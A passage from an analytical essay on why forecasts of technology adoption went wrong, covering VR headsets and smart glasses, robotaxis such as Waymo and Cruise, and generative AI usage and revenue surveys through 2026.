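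Regulators didn't keep headsets off the market either. The remaining explanations for low adoption are how headsets feel to wear, which is partly a capability problem, and how much people want to do in them.

### Why headsets make people sick

The usual explanation for nausea in VR is sensory conflict. Organs in the inner ear detect when the head turns or speeds up, and the brain compares their signals with what the eyes see. James Reason and Joseph Brand argued in *Motion Sickness* (1975) that people feel ill when the combination of signals differs from what the brain has learned to expect. Below deck on a ship, the inner ear senses movement while the cabin looks still. In VR, the eyes often see movement while the inner ear senses none. People whose balance organs don't work hardly ever get motion sick, which supports the theory, but the theory doesn't explain well why some people suffer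 much more than others.

Headsets produce at least two conflicts of this kind, and only one, the delay in updating the picture, is an engineering fault. When the wearer turns their head, the headset has to measure the movement, draw a new picture and display it. If the head turns at 100 degrees a second and this takes a tenth of a second, the picture lags 10 degrees behind. Modern headsets cut the delay to about 20 milliseconds or less, and the lag to about 2 degrees or less. They hide most of what remains by predicting where the head will be.

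The other conflict arises when the wearer moves through the virtual world without moving in the real one. When a player uses a joystick to run down a corridor, the eyes see movement but the inner ear senses that the body is still. A sharper or faster screen doesn't help and may make the illusion of movement stronger. Designers address the problem by letting players jump instantly from place to place, darkening the edges of the view during movement, or making games in which the player stays put. Many people also get used to it after repeated sessions, but they have to tolerate feeling ill during the first few. Saredakis and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of VR sickness in 2020 and found an average dropout rate of about 16 percent in the experiments that reported dropouts.

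Weight is another complaint. A Quest 3 weighs about 500 grams, most of it in front of the face. The headset also cuts the wearer off from other people in the room, though cameras that show the surroundings have reduced this problem. Llamas and Ubrani (2025) expected headsets to appeal mainly to gamers even after new models arrived. They thought glasses, too, would depend on fashion and comfort as well as technology.

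### Headsets that people stopped using

In October 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the data, that more than half of Meta's Quest headsets were no longer in use six months after purchase. Internal documents showed that Horizon Worlds, Meta's social VR world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, though Meta had originally aimed for 500,000 by the end of that year. Most visitors didn't return after the first month. In February 2023 *The Verge* reported that a Meta executive had told staff the company had sold nearly 20 million Quests, but that recent buyers were less keen than earlier ones. This information was leaked, but Meta had little reason to make its results look worse internally than they were.

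In a spring 2023 survey of American teenagers by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29 percent owned a VR device, but only 4 percent of those owners used it daily and 14 percent used it weekly. A forecaster who counted only owners would have overestimated how close VR was to becoming normal among teenagers.

Headset makers lose more than exercise bike makers do when buyers stop using the product. Headset makers earn much of their income from games and apps, and a social world such as Horizon Worlds needs other people in it.

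Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus, had predicted this. In a 2018 blog post, *Free Isn't Cheap Enough*, he argued that if everyone in the developed world were given a headset and a computer to run it, the vast majority would stop using them within weeks or months. He had left Facebook the year before and still believed in VR, but he thought no existing or imminent headset was good enough for the mass market at any price. Meta tested much of his claim when it began selling the Quest 2 for $299 in 2020. The Quest 2 sold far better than earlier headsets, but many buyers stopped using it, which supports Luckey's view that price was not the main obstacle.

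### Competing with better screens

Forecasters often judged VR by how much it had improved, while buyers compared it with what they already had. Suppose that, after allowing for the discomfort, watching a film in a headset was worth 40 points to someone in 2016 and 70 in 2025. If watching a film on the living-room television went from 60 points to 80 over the same period, that person would still choose the television, even though the headset had improved more.

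Goldman Sachs expected headset prices to fall much as the prices of earlier electronics had. In one chart, it cited average declines of 8.6 percent a year for flat-screen televisions and 13.4 percent for tablets. These figures supported the forecast, but it is easy to miss that televisions and tablets compete with headsets and were getting cheaper too. A television whose price falls 8.6 percent a year is 59 percent cheaper after ten years, and several people can watch it together.

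McKinsey's survey had a similar flaw. It found that 59 percent of consumers preferred at least one metaverse experience to "its physical alternative", and that shopping was among the most popular choices. But people who don't want to go to a shop can already buy shoes on a phone within minutes, so the survey's comparison gives little indication of whether they would rather use a headset.

In his 2021 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *Meta (Facebook) Connect 2021 Metaverse Event Transcript*, Zuckerberg compared VR with screens, which he said couldn't convey the full range of human expression or give people a deep feeling of presence. That is probably true of a grid of faces on a laptop. But presence isn't all people want from a call, and on a laptop they can also take notes, drink coffee and show their own faces. Like Molnar, who expected the Picturephone to displace the telephone, Zuckerberg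 was right that the new medium offered something the old one lacked, but he overestimated how often people would want it.

### Where VR succeeded

Goldman expected video games to be the first consumer market for VR, and they were. *Beat Saber*, in which players cut flying blocks in time to music, has sold millions of copies. *Gorilla Tag*, a game of chase in which players move by swinging their arms, had earned more than $100 million by 2024. In *Beat Saber* the player mostly stands in one place, which avoids the conflict between eyes and inner ear. Both games also depend on moving the whole body, so a television and a gamepad are poor substitutes.

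Employers use VR where practice is expensive, dangerous or hard to arrange. In 2018 Walmart announced it would send 17,000 headsets to its American stores to train staff for situations such as the holiday rush. Surgeons, soldiers and pilots also practise in simulators, some of which use headsets. The sessions are short, the employer pays, and trainees would otherwise have to practise in a real operating theatre or a crowded shop.

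VR also has medical uses. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an eight-week VR programme that teaches relaxation and other skills to people with chronic lower-back pain. In the main trial, 66 percent of patients said their pain fell by more than 30 percent, compared with 41 percent of a control group who watched two-dimensional videos in a headset. Both groups wore headsets, so the novelty of the device alone can't easily explain the difference.

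These uses are real but small compared with the forecasts. Goldman expected 3.4 million users in healthcare and 0.7 million in the military by 2025, but hundreds of millions in games and entertainment. Its $80 billion forecast depended mostly on consumers, who were to provide 60 percent of software revenue.

### Smart glasses

While headset sales fell, sales of smart glasses, a simpler product, rose quickly. Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, a microphone, speakers and an AI assistant, and most have no display. Meta sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025 and reported that daily use had tripled in a year, according to UploadVR's *Meta Connect 2026 Dates Confirmed*. IDC (2026) forecasts that companies will ship about 13.6 million pairs without displays in 2026, at an average price of $376.

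The smart glasses cost close to what Goldman had assumed for headsets, so buyers were willing to wear a computer on their face at that price. The glasses do much less than a Quest, but they don't make people sick, and owners can wear them while doing something else. People who need glasses were going to wear a pair anyway, so the new function spread as video calls had, by being added to something people already used.

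The earlier forecasts were wrong even if smart glasses are counted. Glasses without displays provide neither VR nor Kurzweil's three-dimensional pictures. Even if all 7 million pairs Meta sold in 2025 count towards Goldman's total, the forecast was about nine times too high. Smart glasses also carry a risk of permission error that VR headsets mostly avoid, because the glasses' cameras point at other people. In 2013 and 2014, some bars and restaurants banned Google Glass, an earlier model with a camera and a small display.

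### Is mass adoption only delayed?

On Meta's earnings call in October 2026, quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*, Zuckerberg said he still believed the path to glasses combining the physical and digital worlds would "come through VR first", but that Meta would invest in VR more slowly and prioritize AI. A month earlier, he had acknowledged that many people were less interested in wearing a headset.

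His answer is a pair of VR glasses that weigh about 100 grams, a fifth as much as a Quest 3, because a separate box, connected by cable, does the computing. They go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) gives their sharpness as 37 pixels per degree of view, compared with about 25 for the Quest 3, and notes that Meta advertises them mainly as a personal cinema. Other companies already sell glasses that act as a large screen for a phone or games console. According to IDC, shipments of such glasses rose 79.8 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and nearly caught up with those of mixed-reality headsets.

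The best argument that VR adoption is only delayed is that headset weight was a capability problem. If headsets were too heavy for anyone to enjoy wearing for long, Goldman's forecasters misjudged the engineering, and people never had the chance to accept or reject comfortable VR. The videophone's history also shows that a use can spread decades late in a different product. But lighter glasses won't stop joystick movement from causing nausea, and a personal cinema competes with televisions that keep getting cheaper.

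Omdia's forecast of a recovery in headset sales also depends on a product that doesn't exist yet, a cheaper Vision Pro from Apple. If Apple releases one, Omdia expects growth to return in 2028, with sales of 5 million standalone headsets, which would still be fewer than in 2025.

The new glasses will be a better test of comfort than of price. If they sell poorly at $1,300, believers in the technology can blame the price, as they did with the Vision Pro. If they sell well, the number of owners still wearing them six months later will be more informative than the number sold.

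## Self-driving cars

Most early forecasters imagined a private car that could drive itself anywhere. Companies eventually built robotaxis instead, which they own and customers hail through an app. A robotaxi needs no driver within a mapped area. Hardly anyone could ride in one before about 2023, so most of the forecasts failed before customers' tastes could matter. VR headsets, by contrast, were on sale for a few hundred dollars, so people could try one and decide they didn't want it.

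### Forecasts from 2012 to 2020

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Volunteers in Phoenix began riding in 2017, with a safety driver on board |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | None |
| Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, in 2022 |
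| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless by 2021; private car ownership all but over in big US cities by 2025 | Neither happened |
| RethinkX, 2017 | Fleets of self-driving electric cars provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030 | About 0.01% of miles in late 2026 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for rides in 2022 |
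| Waymo, 2018 | Up to a million rides a day by about 2022 | Just over 70,000 a day in 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | A million robotaxis by 2020 | None |

Brin came closest, partly because "experience" could mean a ride with an engineer ready to take over. Ford's forecast was mainly about capability, while Zimmer forecast adoption and assumed the capability would exist.

The think tank RethinkX made the boldest adoption forecast. In its 2017 report, James Arbib and Tony Seba argued that robotaxis would be four to ten times cheaper per mile than buying a new car, and that people would switch within ten years of regulators approving the technology. The forecast therefore depended on the technology working, regulators approving it and rides being cheap enough. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project and now the largest American operator, drives about 6 million miles a week, including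 miles without passengers, while Americans drive about 63 billion. To reach 95 percent of American mileage by the end of 2030, robotaxi mileage would have to double about every three and a half months for four years. A more recent expert panel forecast only driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips in 2030, and ride-hailing is a small part of all driving.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

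| Brooks's prediction for driverless taxis | Not before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted service in one major US city | 2021 | Cruise began one in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Service in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in October 2026 |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
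| A major city reserves an area for driverless cars | 2027 (but by 2031) | No city has |

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, compared this record with a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. Brooks (2023) had already recorded that none of the million robotaxis Musk predicted for 2020 existed yet.

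Brooks was much more accurate than the executives, but the format of his predictions also made them harder to get wrong. "Not before 2028" fails only if the event happens before then, and it stays correct however late the event happens. The prediction about reserved areas is a stricter test because it also has a deadline, and Brooks now thinks it was too optimistic.

Brooks's scoring also depends on what counts as driverless. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice, so he doesn't accept that the San Francisco service disproves his prediction for 2032, although he admits it "looks and feels like this". In mid-2026, however, he relaxed the definition for his 50-city prediction to allow remote help, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. By that looser standard, the 50-city prediction still looks safe, but the one for 2032 was about eight years too pessimistic. He also expected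 Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, and it passed that number by spring.

### Why the capability came late

By 2010 Google's cars had completed ten routes of 100 miles each on public roads in California, with a safety driver on board. Waymo didn't open its driverless service to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between a successful demonstration and a car that is safe without a human driver. Suppose a self-driving car needs a human to intervene once every 1,000 miles on average. It will complete a 100-mile demonstration without help about nine times in ten. American drivers have a crash serious enough for the police to record about once every 500,000 miles. If even 1% of the interventions prevent such a crash, the car on its own would crash about five times as often as a human driver.

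Proving that a car is safe takes even longer. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it killed people no more often than human drivers do. If the fleet's true rate is F deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−Fn). For that chance to fall to 5 percent, n has to be about 3/F. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to do that, and any major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

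Waymo passed 300 million driverless miles only in October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). At its current pace, it could drive 275 million miles in under a year. None of the executives who promised driverless cars by 2020 had a fleet that could have driven that far by then.

Each kind of situation that causes trouble is rare, but there are very many kinds. Brooks describes one outside his house in November 2025, when a Waymo repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck whose nine-foot load stuck out. He blocked it on foot three times before it turned around, probably on instructions from a remote worker. A person would have understood at once what the truck was doing.

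A bigger failure followed on 20 December, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases also to request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. The procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. As the fleet grows, it encounters rare events more often. At 6 million miles a week, something that happens once in a million miles happens about six times a week. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't programmed to handle.

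How much the cars still depend on people is disputed. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that remote workers were believed to step in every few miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed California data for the third quarter of 2026, which include 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles, or one every 206 miles. If the data leave out requests that staff answered while the car was moving, the true rate of assistance is higher. Even so, one stop every 206 miles is rare enough for one worker to look after many cars, though far more frequent than a human taxi driver's calls for help.

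### Where robotaxis stood in late 2026

*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo raised $16 billion at that valuation in February and operated in 15 American cities by the end of October. In September, Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California, about 357,000 a week, which was 50 percent more than a year earlier. Nationally, the company announced 500,000 paid rides a week in March and still gave the figure as "over half a million" in November, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting site. Recall filings in November covered 4,488 vehicles. A Bloomberg estimate reprinted in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) put more than 1,200 of the cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles around the start of September.

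Half a million rides a week is a lot for a taxi company, but in 15 metropolitan areas with more than 60 million people, it amounts to less than one ride a week for every hundred residents.

The safety record is good. Waymo (2026) reported 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. Waymo has an interest in the comparison, but a slightly generous human benchmark could not explain a reduction this large. In California, the company reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, or 6 per million miles, down from 291 collisions the quarter before. These counts include any contact, however minor. Deaths are still too rare to compare with human drivers' record confidently.

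Waymo's fares are far higher than RethinkX forecast. In spring 2025 the price-comparison app Obi found that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with about $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. If those rides were about as long as the recent Californian average of 4.25 miles, Waymo charged almost $5 a mile. Owning a new car costs roughly 80 cents a mile, so RethinkX's forecast implied a fare of 20 cents a mile at most. Waymo probably loses money even at $5 a mile. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that loss may be investment in new cities. But 47.9 percent of Waymo's Californian miles that quarter carried no passenger, up from 41.1 percent, and empty miles cost nearly as much as full ones.

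Chinese companies have advanced at a similar pace. Baidu, the search company, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. It said its latest robotaxi cost under $30,000, and in 2024 it offered discounted rides in Wuhan for as little as 4 yuan, or about 55 cents. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets in several Chinese cities. Baidu won permission to charge for fully driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, two months after Cruise won the same permission in San Francisco. The two countries regulate very differently, so the close timing suggests that both were waiting mainly for the technology.

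### What people told pollsters

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, regularly surveys roughly 1,000 American adults about how they would feel riding in a self-driving vehicle. In 2016, 75 percent of drivers were afraid to ride in one. The share fell to 63 percent in late 2017, then rose to 73 percent in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2025, 61 percent were afraid, 13 percent would trust the car and 26 percent were unsure. The early figures aren't strictly comparable with the later ones, because far more people now choose "unsure".

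Fear is also a poor measure of demand. Many people are afraid of flying and fly anyway. In a 2025 AAA survey, 53 percent of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 adults, 56 percent said they would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. The other 44 to 47 percent would have been far more customers than any company could carry, even though a forecaster could have read either result as rejection by the majority.

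In 2025 the market-research firm J.D. Power found that about three-quarters of people who had ridden in robotaxis had confidence in self-driving vehicles, compared with about a fifth of the general public. The difference may arise because people who were never afraid ride first, rather than because riding reduces fear.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 adults hold the opinions AAA found in 2025, so 130 trust the cars, 260 are unsure and 610 are afraid. Half of those who trust the cars, 15 percent of the unsure and 2 percent of the afraid then take a ride, and nobody's opinion changes. Of the 116 riders, 56 percent trust the cars, compared with 7 percent of everyone else. This 49-point gap is nearly as large as the one J.D. Power found.

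To separate the two explanations, researchers need to question the same people before and after a ride. A Chinese team led by Zhigang Xu did this in 2018 with about 300 students, who trusted an automated car more after riding in it. Because the riders were students on a test track, the result may not apply to nervous older passengers in traffic. Citywide polls also help because they include people who never ride. GrowSF, a political group friendly to the technology industry, found that 44 percent of San Francisco voters supported robotaxis in 2023 and 67 percent did in 2025. People moving in and out can't explain a 23-point rise in two years. Both explanations are probably true. Willing people ride first, and some of the others change their minds after riding, hearing from friends or seeing the cars drive past every day without incident.

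### Why stated intentions were a poor guide

Purchase intentions usually overstate sales, but robotaxi surveys seem to have erred in the other direction, at least about whether there would be enough customers to start a service. Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta examined when intentions can be relied on in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (2007), which drew on data about a wide range of products. They found that intentions are more closely correlated with purchases:

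- for existing products than for new ones
- for durable goods than for non-durable ones
- over short periods than over long ones
- when the question names a brand or model instead of a whole category
- when the outcome is how many people try the product, not total sales
- when respondents compare several products instead of judging one alone

AAA's question does poorly on nearly every criterion. It was about a new service that most respondents wouldn't be able to use for years, and it covered self-driving vehicles in general. It didn't compare them with alternatives such as a human driver, a bus or walking. A taxi ride also isn't a durable good. A better question would be whether the respondent would take a Waymo across town this evening for $20 if an Uber cost $16.

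Customers in San Francisco have faced almost exactly that choice, and many paid more for the Waymo, although Brooks usually found the wait longer. Tens of thousands of people had already signed up when Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). There is demand at the present scale, but we can't infer from it how many people would give up a car, because early customers are the keenest, and a tourist who takes one ride for fun counts the same as a commuter.

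The first sign of weaker demand may have appeared in 2026. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. With about a month to go, FutureSearch's median forecast for the next announced figure was 650,000 a week. In California, rides fell 3 percent between the second and third quarters while miles rose 18 percent. Hubbard suggests several explanations, including cars preparing for new areas, a pause in freeway service, and a fleet that grew faster than demand.

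### Permission

American rules on robotaxis vary by state. Arizona's governor explicitly allowed cars without drivers in March 2018, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public there until October 2020, and only in quiet suburbs of Phoenix. The state's rules would have allowed an earlier start. California required separate permits to test without a driver and to charge for rides, and the process took much longer.

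In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars blocked traffic and got in the way of fire engines. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

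Cruise's handling of the accident did more damage. Its staff tried to show officials a video of the whole event, but a bad internet connection interrupted it, and nobody from the company told them about the dragging. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. Lawyers hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The company later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

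California suspended only Cruise, although the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that the authorities had ordered robotaxis in general off the streets, vindicating the sceptics. Waymo kept driving in San Francisco and opened to everyone eight months later. Losing permission to operate helped end Cruise but did much less to delay the industry. A software mistake had started Cruise's crisis, and General Motors gave growing competition and the cost of expanding as its reasons for leaving. In 2022 Cruise was already losing $5 million a day with only about 32 cars in its San Francisco service.

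Bystanders can obstruct a service too. Protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd burned a Waymo in the city's Chinatown in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Hubbard notes that the Los Angeles protests reduced ridership until September. Vandalism has raised costs and interrupted service, but it hasn't forced Waymo out of any city.

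Unions have had more effect in places where robotaxis haven't started. The Teamsters, who represent many professional drivers, supported California bills to require a human in self-driving heavy trucks, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The union also backed a proposal in Boston to require a human in every self-driving vehicle. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support among legislators. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that in some places Waymo can start paid rides within months of mapping a city, but that it moves much more slowly where there are no rules on robotaxis.

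California has recently both expanded and restricted Waymo's service. In August 2026 the state approved the company's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego and across much of the Bay Area and Los Angeles. In November it barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways from May to July after several safety incidents. The cars' performance on freeways was a large part of the reason for the November ban, so the ban reflected a technical problem as well as a permission problem.

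### Dividing up the delay

San Francisco has the best-documented history, so it is the easiest place to estimate how much each kind of error contributed to the delay. General Motors promised driverless service in dense cities by the end of 2019. Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, 54 months after that deadline.

For the first 27 months, until March 2022, Waymo didn't carry even its own employees in the city without a safety driver. It then tested for about nine months before applying in December 2022 to charge the public. Capability therefore accounts for about 36 months. The regulator took eight months to approve the application. Waymo needed another ten months to build up its fleet and work through a waiting list that nearly 300,000 people had joined. Those ten months mostly reflect the cost and difficulty of adding cars.

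| Kind of error | Best estimate of its share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 67% | 50–80% |
| Permission | 15% | 0–35% |
| Cost | 19% | 0–20% |
| Acceptance | About 0% | 0–5% |

The ranges come from moving disputed months from one cause to another. If the regulator hesitated because the cars blocked fire engines, its eight-month delay belongs under capability. If Waymo expanded slowly after October 2023 because it feared being suspended as Cruise was, the last ten months belong under permission. The estimate for acceptance is the most certain, because people were queuing to ride throughout the final stage. But it applies only to the start of the service in one city unusually fond of new technology. Permission would have a much larger share in a state such as New York, where the law still blocks the service.

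These percentages do not apply to RethinkX's forecast for 2030, which also depends on fares falling by about 96 percent. Acceptance could matter far more there. Waymo's customers already take driverless taxis, but RethinkX expected people to give up their cars, and nobody has yet been able to offer Waymo's customers a fare low enough to test this.

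## Generative AI from 2022 to 2026

Generative AI produces text, pictures, computer code and other material on request. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, was its first mass-market product. OpenAI underestimated how many people would use it, whereas most forecasters of videophones, headsets and robotaxis expected too many users too soon. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that some employees had bet on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

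The employees made an unusually pure acceptance error. They knew what the chatbot could do, that it would be free, and that no regulator was blocking it. They only had to predict how many people would want to try it, and even the most optimistic employee's estimate was too low by a factor of at least ten.

### The AI Digest survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected predictions from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the results.

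| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches an expert's reference solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
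| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though the best one, for FrontierMath, was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was below 24 percent, so o3 had exceeded it before 2025 began. The median from people who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The overall median came within a point of the result partly because these errors cancelled out.

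The forecasters did worst on Cybench. The organisers had told them that the best score so far was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent. The median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45 percent would have put the forecast at 72 percent and halved the error.

The revenue forecast also started from an outdated figure. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion in annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecast,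 by a factor of 4.8 in a year.

Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could give a range that they were 80 percent confident would contain the answer. Between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained the answer on the benchmark questions, but only 58 percent did on revenue.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. She noted that she had been too optimistic about most benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of what people usually say about AI forecasts. Her median revenue forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion.

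The respondents were far from typical. The organisers recruited them through social media, a mailing list and their own contacts. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10 percent. People with these views had more reason than most to overestimate AI's commercial success, so their low revenue forecast is more surprising.

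Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three members of the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting fast and dangerous progress, did particularly well on the question about public concern. They were alarmed about AI themselves but still saw that the public would be slow to rank it as its top concern. Their results are a reason to doubt that the forecast of public concern can be explained the same way, by worried people expecting everyone else to start worrying soon.

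Revenue and public concern are both social outcomes, but they depend on different things. Revenue depends on the people who want a product most. A company that pays $200 a month for each of 1,000 programmers brings in as much as 10,000 households paying $20, regardless of what other people think of the product. The concern figure comes from a monthly Gallup poll that asks people to name the country's most important problem, so someone who dislikes AI intensely may still answer "inflation" or "immigration". In a poll of 1,000 adults, the forecast of 2 percent is only 20 people, and the result is about six.

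Neither question was strictly an adoption forecast, because the survey had no question about how many people would use AI or how often. Revenue depends on price as well as on the number of customers and how much they use the product. Still, the forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks, and no regulator suddenly opened the market, so most of the error that remains after correcting the baseline was probably about demand. The main alternative explanation is that the models became more useful in ways the benchmarks didn't measure, in which case the error was partly about capability. Either way, the survey is a counterexample to the claim that enthusiasts always overestimate how quickly people will adopt their technology.

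### How much people and firms use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a national survey of AI use, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes. In August 2025 they found that 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up from 45 percent a year earlier. By their estimate, only about 20 percent of people used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first PC. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that in 2025, 33 percent of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, and 15 percent had used it for work.

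More recent figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The center asked about 1,300 American adults how often they had used AI in the past month, first in February and March and then in June and July. The table compares the June and July results with those of Bick and colleagues.

| Measure | Figure |
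|---|---|
| Americans aged 18–64 who used generative AI, August 2025 | 55% |
| American adults who used AI at least a few times in the past month, summer 2026 | 59% |
| American adults who used it almost every day, summer 2026 | 16% |
| Share of American working hours spent using generative AI, August 2025 | 5.7% |
| Share of American working hours that users said it saved, August 2025 | 1.6% |

Averaged over all workers, including those who never use it, generative AI is used for 5.7 percent of a 40-hour week, or a little over two hours, and saves about 38 minutes. An economist who forecast productivity from the 55 percent figure alone would greatly overestimate the gain.

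Annenberg's two surveys also show that figures for how often people use AI are uncertain. The share who used AI almost every day fell from 22 percent in the spring to 16 percent in the summer, and the share who never used it rose from 16 to 21 percent. School holidays may explain part of the fall, but daily use also dropped from 17 to 11 percent among people over 65. Perhaps some people used AI less, or stopped noticing it in products they use all the time. In a 2025 Pew survey, by contrast, 31 percent of American adults said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

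Estimates for companies vary even more. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. When it began asking about use in any part of the business, the figure rose to about 17 percent within weeks. Eurostat found that 20 percent of European firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. But when Nicholas Bloom and other economists surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries, about 70 percent said their firms used it. Most firms are small, so a survey that counts every firm equally gives a much lower figure than one that gives more weight to large employers.

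The executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average. More than 80 percent of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar results in Denmark, where they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official pay records. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, and chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024.

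Online surveys produce the highest adoption figures. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which Stanford HAI describes, found that 58 percent of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, including about half of those in most European countries. Eurostat's 15 percent, recalculated as a share of only Europeans with jobs, is still less than a quarter. Melbourne asked about all kinds of AI and Eurostat only about generative AI, but people who take online surveys are probably also more likely to use chatbots.

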